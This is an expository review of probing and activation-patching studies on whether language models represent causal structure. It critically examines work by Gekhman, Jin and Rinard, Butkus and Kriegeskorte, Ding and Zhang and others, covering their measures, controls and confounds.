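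Farquhar and colleagues tried this on movie reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When the prompts ended in one of the two words, the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the word perfectly. When the prompt instead reported that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the probes' outputs agreed with her reported opinion. The researchers could not tell whether these probes tracked her opinion or only whether two words in the prompt matched.

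Probes trained with labels worked well in all their experiments, so the banana result is not direct evidence against such probes. But labels record what the experimenter knows, which may differ from what the model represents. In the smoking example, a probe trained on the stipulated answers and another trained on the everyday ones might both succeed, and we still wouldn't know which answer the model relies on.

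### Measuring hidden knowledge

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tried to make the comparison fairer, because recognising one answer as wrong doesn't require knowing the right one. They take many candidate answers to the same question and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. Their measure of knowledge, K, is the share of these pairs in which a scoring rule puts the correct answer strictly higher. They say a model has hidden knowledge when a rule that uses its hidden states has a higher average K than every rule that uses only its output probabilities.

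One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table gives the scores for six answers from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
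| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. Ranked by generation probability, "Volvo" scores above three incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K = 3/8. Ranked by the model's judgment of each answer, "Volvo Buses" scores above three incorrect answers and "Volvo" above two, so K = 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but ties don't count. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so K = 1. But K depends only on the order of the scores. The probe's highest score was below one half, so as a true/false classifier it would have rejected all six answers.

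Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. A second language model judged whether each answer was correct. The probe's average K was higher than that of the best output-based rule by 57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama and 40% on average across the three models. These percentages are relative, so a probe score of 0.70 would be 40% higher than an output-based score of 0.50. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

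The training data contained none of the tested facts, so the probe could not have learned who makes the B58 from that data. Its training examples came mostly from questions the model answered correctly, which partly addresses the concern about whose knowledge the labels record. But the output-based rules got no training. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible output-based rule, whereas the study compared it with three, using prompts not tuned for accuracy. The size of the gap between the probe and these rules is therefore less certain than its existence, and better prompts might narrow it.

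The practical gain was also modest. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. The study never altered the hidden states, so it does not show that the information the probe found contributes to the models' answers.

### Readable, but no lever on the output

Three studies from 2026 did alter them. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The study covers six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, eight stages of training and four kinds of simple task. From the earliest stage, 1,000 training steps out of 143,000, probes recovered the target with an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every size. The models' own outputs improved much more slowly, with the largest model's AUROC rising from 0.524 to 0.909 over training.

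Xun then added the probe's direction to the hidden state and compared the effect on the answer with that of random directions of the same length. The edit had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage. It made the answer worse in four, all within the first 2,000 steps. It helped in one, but the benefit was gone by the next stage. With 48 tests and a cutoff of two standard deviations, we would expect about two clear effects by chance.

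Xun's subtitle is "Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal". The results support the first half better than the second, because steering did not work reliably at any stage. In the two largest models, measurement noise exceeded the largest effect found anywhere in the study, so a small effect there could have gone unnoticed. The largest model answered fairly well by the end of training, so it must have been using information about the answer. The study shows only that one particular edit failed, and Jiang's example shows why that is weak evidence that the information goes unused. A probe that is nearly perfect after 1,000 steps may also be reading little more than the wording of the prompt.

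How the experimenter fits the probe can matter too. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number instead of a Yes or No. Along any principal direction of the hidden states (one of the uncorrelated directions into which their variation divides), such a probe has the weight

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and n is the number of examples. Suppose that one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5, while another barely varies, with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates. With λ/n = 0.1, they become about 0.45 and 0.01.

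They tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts about people's years of birth. They took a prompt about a person born in the 1920s and another about a person born in the 1980s, copied the hidden state's component along the probe's direction from the second prompt to the first, and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the 1980s. The probe without a penalty fitted the birth years best, with an error of 0.07 against 0.25 for a penalised one, but copying along its direction left the squared error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no edit. Copying along the penalised probe's direction reduced it to 7.1. A direction trained specifically to change the output reduced it to 6.4, still nearly half the error with no edit.

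Testing on new people would have exposed the bad probe, because its error was 0.05 on the examples it was fitted to and 0.38 on the others. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial random process, the probe without a penalty was more accurate than the one with a penalty even on new data, and its direction still had almost no effect. High accuracy on held-out items therefore doesn't guarantee that the model uses the probe's direction. The theory covers only numerical targets. Most Yes/No probes, including those of Choo and colleagues, already have a penalty, but researchers rarely choose its strength the way Emneby and colleagues did, by testing the effect on the output.

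Basu and colleagues asked whether good readings of a model's hidden states could be used to correct its mistakes. They used 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which physicians judged to contain a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144, or 45%, while a probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. They then tried four kinds of edit, one of them on Steerling-8B, a model with a built-in layer of named medical concepts.

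| Edit, at its best setting | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising features associated with hazards (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding the average difference between detected and missed cases, layer 22 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding the same kind of difference, layer 23 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

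The first edit did no better than setting random concepts. The second changed nothing, but the same edit with random features also changed nothing, so the edit may have been too weak to test anything. Basu and colleagues call the third "activation patching", although it adds an average difference rather than copying a state from another run. Even the best edit left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected.

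The headline result, a "53-percentage-point gap" between Qwen's knowledge and its behavior, is much less secure. It subtracts the share of hazards detected from an AUROC, which is a different measure. It also depends on a keyword list to decide whether a reply flagged a hazard. With a better list, Qwen's measured detection rate rose to 73% and the gap fell to 25 points.

The probe may also have taken a shortcut by recognising who wrote the text. One physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only this difference would be right in 320 of the 400 cases (80%), with an AUROC of 0.83. The probe did better than that, so writing style can't fully explain its success. But its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer, which suggests that much of what it read was in the text's vocabulary and depended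 little on any medical judgement by the model.

### Controls for a convincing study

A study that claims to have found an answer inside a model should first show that the answer can't be read from the prompt alone. To check this, researchers can train the same kind of classifier on the words alone and on the earliest layer. Choo and colleagues ran the text-only comparison and added 220 requests with misleading wording, such as one that mentions a report titled "Current Stock" but supplies the number it asks for. On these requests, their probes beat the best text-based classifier by about 20 to 24 percentage points. This check is especially important for causal prompts, because words like "prevents" and "causes" can reveal the answer. The probe should also work on new stories and fail on control labels that follow the story rather than the causal relation.

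To compare a probe fairly with the model's stated answers, researchers should test both on the same questions and score them by the same measure. They should also try several prompts and ideally give the model as much training on the task as the probe had. Otherwise, a gap between the probe and the stated answers, such as the one Ding and Zhang report on causal questions, may partly reflect a badly worded question.

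To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change it. After an erasure, a new probe should fail, and removing the same number of random directions should do much less harm. After a patch between matched prompts, the output should move to the answer that fits the source prompt, while answers to unrelated questions stay the same. A null result means little unless the same kind of edit has worked in another case. Emneby and colleagues chose years of birth because earlier work had already found a birth-year direction that changes Llama's output. Networks whose causal structure the experimenter built or knows offer a similar advantage.

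An answer read from hidden states must pass one more test before it counts as the model's own. If a patch changes the model's internal representation from "smoking prevents cancer" to "smoking causes cancer", it should affect more than the reply to the question the probe was trained on. The model should also change its answer about whether banning cigarettes would lower the cancer rate in that hypothetical world, and continue a story set there differently.

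## Do language models represent causal structure internally at all?

Small transformers trained on artificial text can learn to represent the causal structure behind it. Artificial text helps because the experimenter writes the structural causal model that generates it, so researchers can check the network's hidden states against the correct structure. In one study, researchers altered the network's representation of that structure, and its answers changed to match. The evidence for large language models trained on ordinary text is much thinner.

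### A robot whose path the text leaves out

Jin and Rinard (2024) observe in *Latent Causal Probing* that text often has causes it doesn't mention. They ask whether a model trained only to predict the text learns to represent these causes.

Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on a million examples about a robot on an 8 by 8 grid. Each example gives the initial grid, the final grid and a program of six to ten actions, such as "move" or "turn left", that leads from one to the other. In the structural causal model, each action and the grid before it produce the next grid, but the text leaves out the grids in between. After training, the transformer wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new pairs of grids. Jin and Rinard then gave it random programs and trained probes to predict, after each action, the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock. In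 these tests they replaced the final grid with a copy of the initial one, so that it couldn't reveal the outcome.

The hidden states also record the actions, so a powerful probe could read off the program and run it itself. To measure how much the probe was computing itself, Jin and Rinard created new labels that recorded where the robot would be if "turn right" meant "turn left", "turn left" meant "move" and "move" meant "turn right". A probe that runs programs itself should learn these meanings as easily as the true ones, but the language model had learned only from the true ones. If probes are more accurate with the true meanings, the difference must come from what the model learned.

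The difference is acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′), where the first letter stands for the rules behind the model's training text and the second for the rules behind the probe's labels. A more direct measure would be acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M), but it requires training a second language model on the changed rules. Jin and Rinard prove that the first measure never exceeds the more direct one if acc(M, M′) is at least acc(M′, M), and they say this condition holds by symmetry. Symmetry guarantees the condition only when two actions swap meanings, not when three actions rotate them. But when Jin and Rinard swapped only "move" and "turn left", the results were nearly the same.

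The table gives approximate results for two probes, both small neural networks. Grids that follow six to ten actions appear in the model's training text as final grids.

| Grids | Probe | Accuracy with true meanings | Advantage over changed meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6–10 actions | One hidden layer | 48% | 12 points |
| After 6–10 actions | Two hidden layers | 51% | 15 points |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 actions | One hidden layer | 52% | 4 points |
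| After 1–5 or 11–15 actions | Two hidden layers | 58% | 7 points |

The probes were more accurate on the grids the model had never seen, but less of that accuracy came from the model. A study that reported only the probes' accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the model encoded more information about those grids.

The advantage on unseen grids is small but interesting, because the training text doesn't determine what those grids look like. The text would be the same if the robot jumped somewhere at random after its first action and jumped back before its sixth. Yet probes trained on grids after six to ten actions also did better with the true meanings when tested on the earlier grids. The model had extended the ordinary meanings of the actions to those grids.

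In one other comparison, Jin and Rinard swapped "turn left" and "turn right" and found an advantage of about zero. They note that the robot's new path is usually a mirror image of the old one, so hidden states that represent the true path also make the mirrored one easy to decode. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that training on this text made the robot's path more decodable. It doesn't show that the model used the path to write programs, because nobody altered the hidden states.

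### Rewriting a causal arrow

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, did alter them. They listed all 59,049 structural causal models of a simple kind, in which each of four variables is the sum of noise, a constant and the earlier variables multiplied by weights of −1, 0 or 1. They gave each structural model a four-letter name and trained a 12-layer transformer on lines of text that either reported interventions and their noisy results or gave correct answers to counterfactual questions.

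For 1,000 of the structural models, the training text contained only the intervention reports. The network answered counterfactual questions about these models as well as it did about the rest, with average errors of 0.016 and 0.017 respectively. Always giving the average answer would have produced an error of about 2.2. The network can't have memorised these answers, so it must have combined what it learned about each structural model with a general method for counterfactuals.

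They then trained linear probes to read each weight from the hidden state at the last letter of the name. In the first layer, the probes did no better than chance (33%), so the letters themselves don't reveal the weights. In the best layer for each weight, accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. Finally, they adjusted a hidden state until the probe's reading of the weight from the first variable to the second changed from 0 to 1. In the example they plot, the network's predictions moved to the values that the altered structural model implies, which meets the standard for information that a model uses.

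We can't tell from one plotted example how often such edits work. The edit was also made in the third layer, where the probe for that weight was right only 40% of the time. The network answered almost perfectly, although linear probes read several weights poorly at every layer, so some of the structure must be in a form, or at a position in the text, that these probes missed.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte see the result as evidence against Pearl's claim about the limits of such networks, because their network learned passively from text that described interventions. Their example from ordinary prose is *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where Alice eats a cake to find out whether it will change her size.

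### Carrying the noise over to another case

The networks that Miller and colleagues trained had to work out the causal rule from the prompt. Each prompt lists up to 50 pairs of numbers generated by Y = βX + U, where β is the same for every pair but the noise U differs. The network must then predict what Y would have been in one of these pairs if X had been different. Suppose β is 2 and the chosen pair is X = 3, Y = 7. The noise in that pair is 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, so for X = 5 the answer is 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. The network has to estimate β from all the pairs but calculate the noise from the chosen pair alone.

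A 12-layer transformer came close to the best possible error. Three kinds of recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, also learned the task but needed more examples in the prompt. Transformers did better when the researchers spread the same eight attention heads over more layers. With all eight in a single layer, the network did no better with 50 examples than with one, so it apparently learned nothing from them. The training data also had to include roughly ten different settings of the parameter that governs β and the noise.

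Miller and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges in attention, partly because a transformer trained without attention never did better than guessing the average. But that transformer was bound to fail, because attention is the only way a transformer can move information between positions, and without it the network had no access to the earlier pairs when it had to answer. The recurrent networks learned the task without attention, which suggests that the ability depends on having some way to carry information forward.

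They also looked inside transformers trained on a harder version of the task, which used simulated populations of predators and prey. Given one history of the two populations, the network had to produce the history that would have followed if the starting numbers had been different but the random disturbances had been the same. In a small attention-only transformer, the first layer attended to the marker that separates the two histories. The second layer copied information forward by one step, a pattern known as an induction head, and most of the later layers gave more weight to recent positions.

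None of this work finds the noise in a network's hidden states. Miller and colleagues prove that whenever the noise can be worked out exactly from the observed case, the counterfactual answer can be computed from observed values alone. In the example above, a network could add β times the change in X to the old Y, which gives 7 + 2 × 2 = 11, without computing that the noise was 1. To find out which method a network uses, researchers would have to look for the noise in its hidden states and change it. These networks were also trained directly on counterfactual answers, whereas Butkus and Kriegeskorte withheld such answers for 1,000 structural models.

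### Background, condition and ending

Few studies have looked for a known causal structure in language models trained on ordinary text. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B records of interventions on artificial systems, followed by yes-or-no questions about how each system worked. A linear probe on the last layer recovered substantial information about each system's mechanism, even for families of systems that were not in the probe's training data.

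In *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, Chen, Liu and Wang (2026) tried to recover a whole causal graph without specifying the variables in advance. They had GPT-4 and DeepSeek write 900 short stories in each of three styles: news, fairy tale and plain text. Each story had a background, a condition and an ending. They fed the stories to six open models and compressed each story's last hidden states to 30 numbers. They assumed that these numbers are a linear mixture of three hidden features, and that the features affect one another linearly, with the same causal graph in every style but different strengths. Their algorithm searches for a feature that the others don't influence, removes its effects, and repeats.

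The researchers used common sense to decide that the true graph has arrows from background to condition, from condition to ending and from background to ending. The algorithm recovered all three arrows in Llama Guard, Llama 3.1 Instruct and TinyLlama, and two of the three in Phi-3-Mini, GPT-Neo and BLOOM. An earlier algorithm recovered the full graph only in Llama Guard.

Three variables are too few to prove much. In the assumed graph, every variable is connected to every other, so once the algorithm has connected all three, it can only get their order wrong. A random order would get all three arrows right one time in six, and at least two of them half the time. The features also had no names at first, so Chen and colleagues named them afterwards by training a neural network to predict them from keywords for the background, condition and ending.

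Even with a perfect score, the recovered arrows might reflect the order of the text, because the prompt asked for a background, a condition and an ending in that order, and the stories probably followed it. The graph may also describe the stories rather than the models, since hidden states that merely recorded each story would contain the same pattern of dependence. Chen and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept for their algorithm, which seems a fair description.

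### The impossibility argument

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that common ways of training and prompting language models can't teach them to distinguish between causal graphs that produce similar observations. Their argument concerns tests such as Corr2Cause, in which a model is told which variables correlate and which are independent, and must decide whether a causal claim follows.

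Their theorem is about a model that scores each pair of a question and a possible answer by s = w·φ. Here φ is a vector of features of the pair, with length at most κ, and w is a vector of weights, with length at most B. If the feature vectors for two answers have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − δ, their scores differ by at most

Bκ√(2δ).

With B = κ = 1, a δ of 0.02 allows a difference of 0.2, and a δ of 0.0002 allows only 0.02. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks as the number of variables grows, because the list of correlations gets much longer while the part that decides the answer stays short. The weights would have to grow without limit to keep the scores apart.

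The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Training must leave the features fixed and change only their weights, which researchers call "lazy" training, and the weights must stay bounded. The proof also assumes that the two feature vectors are equally long, which the theorem doesn't state. Two vectors that point the same way have a δ of 0, but if one is twice as long as the other, a weighted sum can easily have different values for them.

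The networks of Jin and Rinard and of Butkus and Kriegeskorte learned their features from scratch, as large language models do in their main training, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Roy and Parbhoo leave open whether learning new features would remove the obstacle.

The theorem is also not specific to causes or passive data. If it limited real models as they suggest, it would apply to any question whose answer depends on a few words in a long prompt. It would also limit their own remedy, in which a language model answers small questions, such as whether one variable changes when we intervene on another, and a separate program uses the answers to choose between graphs. Each question comes with the same long list of correlations, and its two possible answers differ by a single word.

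Their main example compares the chain V1 → V2 → V3 with the fork V1 ← V2 → V3, which they say need opposite answers. But these graphs imply exactly the same independences, so no reasoner can tell them apart from the observations in the prompt, and the right answer is that neither graph follows. The example illustrates the limit that Bareinboim and colleagues proved, which has nothing to do with how a model stores its features.

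The experiments don't settle the matter either. A fine-tuned LLaMA-7B had an F1 score of 0.92 on graphs with up to six variables. On larger graphs, the accuracy of a smaller fine-tuned model, RoBERTa-Large, fell from 70% with 7 to 10 variables to 35% with 21 to 24. But the correct answer to every question about these larger graphs was No, so a program that always said No would have scored 100%. In the full dataset, the share of Yes answers rises from 16% to 46% as the graphs grow. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the model had learned to say Yes more often about large graphs.

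Passive data can also contain more than correlations. *Models with a Cause* proves that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from sequences of tokens if standard causal assumptions hold and the time order is known. If V1 always comes before V2, V2 can't cause V1, which rules out the fork. Math and Lienhart, in *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, use a trained sequence model's predictions to recover causal graphs from streams of events such as vehicle diagnostics. The title overstates the result, because a separate procedure extracts the graph and the model itself may never use it.

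The limit on observational data doesn't apply to causal facts that a text states outright. The geometric bound would matter for those facts only if a model's features for "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking prevents cancer" were almost the same. Researchers can test this directly by checking whether a probe can distinguish the two.

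## Can a model represent the right causal answer and state the wrong one?

In May 2026 Ding and Zhang reported that a model can represent the right causal answer and state the wrong one. According to their abstract, a linear probe recovered the right answer to anti-commonsense questions about 97% of the time, while the models' own Yes or No was right about half the time. The models answered almost perfectly when they could choose between two arrows instead, so they seem to register more about a causal story than their Yes/No answers show. But the 97% and the 50% are not scores on the same questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the models represent but don't state.

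### Probe and answer from one run

Ding and Zhang gave 80 anti-commonsense items from CLadder to nine instruction-tuned models: seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, plus Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. For each prompt, they saved the hidden state at the last token and, from the same run, recorded the probabilities of Yes and No as the next word. They counted the more probable word as the model's stated answer, with no written reasoning before it.

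The researchers fitted the probe on commonsense items only and then applied it unchanged to the anti-commonsense ones. They define the gap as

Δ = Acc_probe − Acc_out,

where Acc_probe is the probe's accuracy at its best layer and Acc_out is the accuracy of the stated answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap is 0.994 − 0.500 = 0.494.

| Model | Probe | Stated answer | Gap | Share of questions answered Yes |
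|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.969 | 0.350 | 0.619 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.994 | 0.475 | 0.519 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.988 | 0.463 | 0.525 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.500 | 0.494 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.994 | 0.525 | 0.469 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.994 | 0.487 | 0.506 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.981 | 0.487 | 0.494 | 95% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.975 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 100% |

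The last column comes from a separate check on the same items, in which some accuracies differed by up to 2.5 points. The gap stays close to 0.5 at every model size above the smallest. Instruction tuning doesn't explain the gap either, since the untuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and 14B showed the same pattern.

Two of the models answered Yes to all 80 questions, and their accuracy was exactly 0.475 because Yes is the right answer to 38 of them. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B answered Yes to almost every question. These results conflict with Ding and Zhang's argument that, because 47.5% of the right answers are Yes, the low scores are not what a model would get by blindly answering Yes.

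The paper describes the stated answers as reverting to common sense, but these models did poorly on the benchmark's questions whether or not common sense matched the evidence. A model that consistently reverted to common sense would get nearly all the anti-commonsense items wrong, not half of them. It should also do well on commonsense items, where common sense and the evidence agree, but Qwen2.5-7B got only 53.7% of those right, three more questions out of 80 than on the anti-commonsense items.

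### What the probe learned to tell apart

The probe's data contain each item in two forms, one asking whether the first variable causes the second and the other asking whether the second causes the first. The label is the direction the question asks about, so there are 160 prompts, half with each label. The models' stated answers were scored on only 80 questions, against the benchmark's own answers. The reported 0.994 confirms this difference, since it is 159 out of 160 and no score out of 80 rounds to it.

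The gap therefore subtracts accuracy on one task from accuracy on another. In the smoking example, "smoking prevents cancer" and "smoking causes cancer" both have an arrow from smoking to cancer but differ in whether the effect is good or bad. So a probe could perfectly distinguish questions about smoking's effect on cancer from questions about cancer's effect on smoking without detecting that difference.

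If a story usually introduces causes before their effects, the probe could predict the label without the causal relation, by learning whether the question names the two variables in the same order as the story. Ding and Zhang concede in their limitations section that the label is "partly confounded with question format".

Their validity checks mostly address other concerns. At two layers fixed in advance, the probe's accuracy was still at least 0.919, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of layer. The logit lens, which applies the model's own final map to the same hidden states, did little better than chance (0.500 to 0.583), so the probe was reading something that this map could not yet turn into an answer. They also assigned a random label to each pair of variables and trained control probes on those labels. The real probes beat the controls by 30 to 36 percentage points. But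 both forms of a question shared the same random label, so a probe that could read only the order of the variables would have failed the control task and passed the real one. The control therefore rules out memorised topics as an explanation, but not the question's format.

Other results suggest that some of the signal comes from surface features of the text. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on commonsense items was already 98.8% accurate at layer 4 of 28. Ding and Zhang also rewrote the 80 items in five ways, including a short version, a passive version and a Chinese translation. New probes trained on each wording were at least 96% accurate, and the gap ranged from 0.26 for the Chinese version to 0.46 for the passive one. But probes trained on one wording and tested on another averaged 67% accuracy, and several combinations were at chance.

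These transfer results don't fit the simplest version of the word-order explanation either. A passive question would normally name the effect first, so a probe that had learned only the order of the names should get nearly every passive question wrong, but the probe trained on the original wording got 84% of them right. The probe trained on passive questions got half of the original ones right. The probes seem to pick up a mixture of the relation and how the prompt words it.

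### The replies from CounterBench and from common sense

Ding and Zhang have two replies to the charge that their probe reads surface features. The first is that it transfers between commonsense and anti-commonsense items. A probe trained on commonsense items was 96.9% accurate on anti-commonsense ones, and one trained on anti-commonsense items was 97.5% accurate on commonsense ones. A probe that had learned what usually causes what should have failed in both cases, so this seems a good answer to the suspicion that theirs reads everyday plausibility.

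Their second reply uses *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a set of about 1,000 counterfactual questions designed to test inference by formal rules instead of everyday knowledge. The questions use invented names for their variables. Most of the models tested did about as well as random guessing. Scores improved with CoIn, the paper's prompting method, which leads a model through repeated steps of reasoning and lets it backtrack.

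At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe trained on CLadder's commonsense items reached 84.4% on CounterBench's "adjacent" questions and 91.3% on its "transitive" questions. Ding and Zhang take this as evidence that deeper layers drop the names and keep an abstract causal direction. But at layer 16, which they use for several of their other analyses, the same test gave only 50.6% and 60.6%. They acknowledge that they chose layer 24 after seeing the CounterBench results, so the higher figures somewhat overstate how well the probe transfers.

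Transfer between these two benchmarks is also less impressive than it sounds, because a shortcut learned on CLadder can work on CounterBench, even though CounterBench uses invented names. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on superficial features of CLadder's questions. Without any representation of a causal graph, it correctly predicted 87% of CLadder's answers and 79.1% of CounterBench's. Several frontier language models scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench in the same study. The random forest predicted the answers rather than the direction of the question, so its success doesn't explain the probe's.

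### Control items without a gap

A fairer test would give the probe and the model the same question. Ding and Zhang came closest to this in their control items, which they wrote to separate direct causes from mere associations.

Ding and Zhang first tested Qwen2.5-14B on a set with 20 items of each type. The probe detected a direct cause even when the text contained no causal verbs, and it did not detect one when they added "a causes b" to a text whose evidence contradicted it. They report that the model's stated answers on the controlled items were right only about half the time. But the probe also wrongly detected a direct cause in all 20 items where two variables only shared a cause, and in 11 of the 20 where they were only correlated. Ding and Zhang attribute these errors to ambiguous templates, and wrote a stricter set.

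The stricter set had 24 items of each of six types. In two types, one variable directly causes the other. In the other four, the variables share a cause, are only correlated, or come with causal wording that the evidence contradicts. Two of the six types can be told apart only by the results of an intervention, not by the variables' observed values.

The probe was right on every one of these items, and so were the models. Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B each answered Yes to all 48 items with a direct cause and No to all 96 without one. The gap here is therefore Δ = 1.000 − 1.000 = 0, although Ding and Zhang write that it "survives" this stricter test. They also say that they base their claim about what the hidden states contain on these items, not on the headline result. These controls are good evidence that the models represent direct causes in short, clearly written stories, and they are also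 evidence that the models can state them.

On variations of the set, the probe and the model's answers disagreed in both directions. When the researchers left both observationally matched types out of the probe's training, its accuracy on the direct-cause type fell to 8.3%, while the model's answers were still all correct. The probe alone would have suggested that the model lacked information that its answers gave correctly. When the items were worded tersely, Mistral-7B answered that there was a cause in every correlation-only case, although the probe classified these cases as non-causal. This is the clearest example in the controlled items of the claimed failure, in which a model represents the right answer and states the wrong one, but it covers only one type of item in one model.

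### Erasing, pushing and replacing

Ding and Zhang edited the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B at layer 27 to test whether the model uses the direction. They began with 30 pairs of commonsense prompts that ask about opposite directions. For each pair, they calculated the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities for the two prompts. The divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more, averaged 0.172.

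They then removed the direction along which the hidden states of such pairs differ most.

| What they removed | Change in the difference between paired outputs |
|---|---|
| The direction from commonsense pairs | −96.3% |
| A sham direction, built the same way from nonsense items | −31.7% |
| Everything LEACE identifies as linear information about the label | −21.6% |
| A random direction | +0.7% |

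The first row shows that this direction accounts for most of the difference in the model's output between the two forms of a question. This is not very surprising, because layer 27 is the last layer and only a normalisation and the final linear map follow it. Removing the main difference between two hidden states at that point will usually make their outputs similar. The test also used commonsense pairs rather than the answers the model got wrong.

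The LEACE row is harder to reconcile with the paper's account. LEACE removes all the information about a label that a linear probe can detect. If it worked as intended here, nearly four fifths of the difference in output remained without that information, so most of the difference came from something else.

Next, they changed only the hidden state's value along the direction. This had no detectable effect. Accuracy on the anti-commonsense items went from 0.500 to 0.512, a difference of one question, and a larger change brought it to 0.487. They rightly describe the result as inconclusive, since their sample was too small to detect a change of less than about ten points. The change was also a poor test of the direction. It moved the value from the average for anti-commonsense items (24.1) to the average for commonsense items (26.3), about half a standard deviation. Copying the value from the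 question about the opposite direction would have been a better test, because the direction was meant to capture that difference.

Finally, they replaced the entire hidden state in 42 anti-commonsense items that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly. Each replacement was the last-token state from a commonsense item that the model had answered correctly, usually one with the same type of causal graph. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers (57%). Using a randomly chosen state corrected 13, and adding the average difference between the two groups of items, instead of replacing the state, corrected 8.

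Ding and Zhang conclude that the full state carries enough information to correct more than half the errors. But the model computes its next word from this state, so replacing it at the last layer makes the model give the donor's answer, whatever the recipient's story says. If the donor's answer is No, the patch counts as a correction whenever No is right for the recipient. The 57% therefore measures how often the two items had the same right answer. To test whether the model used a causal representation, the researchers would have to patch an earlier layer, so that the model still had to combine the donor's state with the recipient's text.

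### Asking for an arrow

The strongest evidence that the models register the stipulated relation comes from their stated answers to other questions. Ding and Zhang kept the stories and changed only the final question. The story always supports the causal claim in these tests, so the right answer is always Yes or the first option.

| Question about the anti-commonsense story | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
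|---|---|---|
| Is it a "real" cause? (Yes/No) | 0.113 | 0.237 |
| Did the one cause the other? (Yes/No) | 0.263 | 0.688 |
| Which way does the arrow point? | 0.713 | 0.975 |
| Choice between two arrows, A and B | 0.988 | 1.000 |

Asking Qwen2.5-7B a different question in words is therefore enough to show that it has registered the direction, without a probe. Because the model can state the direction when asked the right question, contrasting what it represents with what it can say is misleading here. The largest model also did much better on the plain causal question, although the headline gap did not improve with size.

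Replacing Yes and No with other words did not help. On the same stories, Qwen2.5-7B was right 33% of the time with True/False, 29% with the Chinese equivalents, and about 38% with the options "A. Yes, it causes it" and "B. No, it doesn't". The lettered format therefore doesn't explain why the arrow question was easy. A more likely explanation is that the arrow question requires a comparison. A model biased against endorsing any causal claim can still pick which of two claims the story supports better, because the bias affects both equally.

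However, the correct arrow in the arrow test was always option A, so a model that always chose A would score 100%. Qwen2.5-7B did not prefer A in general, because it rejected A most of the time when A meant "Yes". But it may have preferred A when it had no other reason to choose, and the researchers could have checked this by swapping the options. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, makes a similar point about Yes/No questions, in which the verdict, the answer word and its printed position all coincide. Reversing such a question cannot show which of the three changed the reply, so Huang varies them separately.

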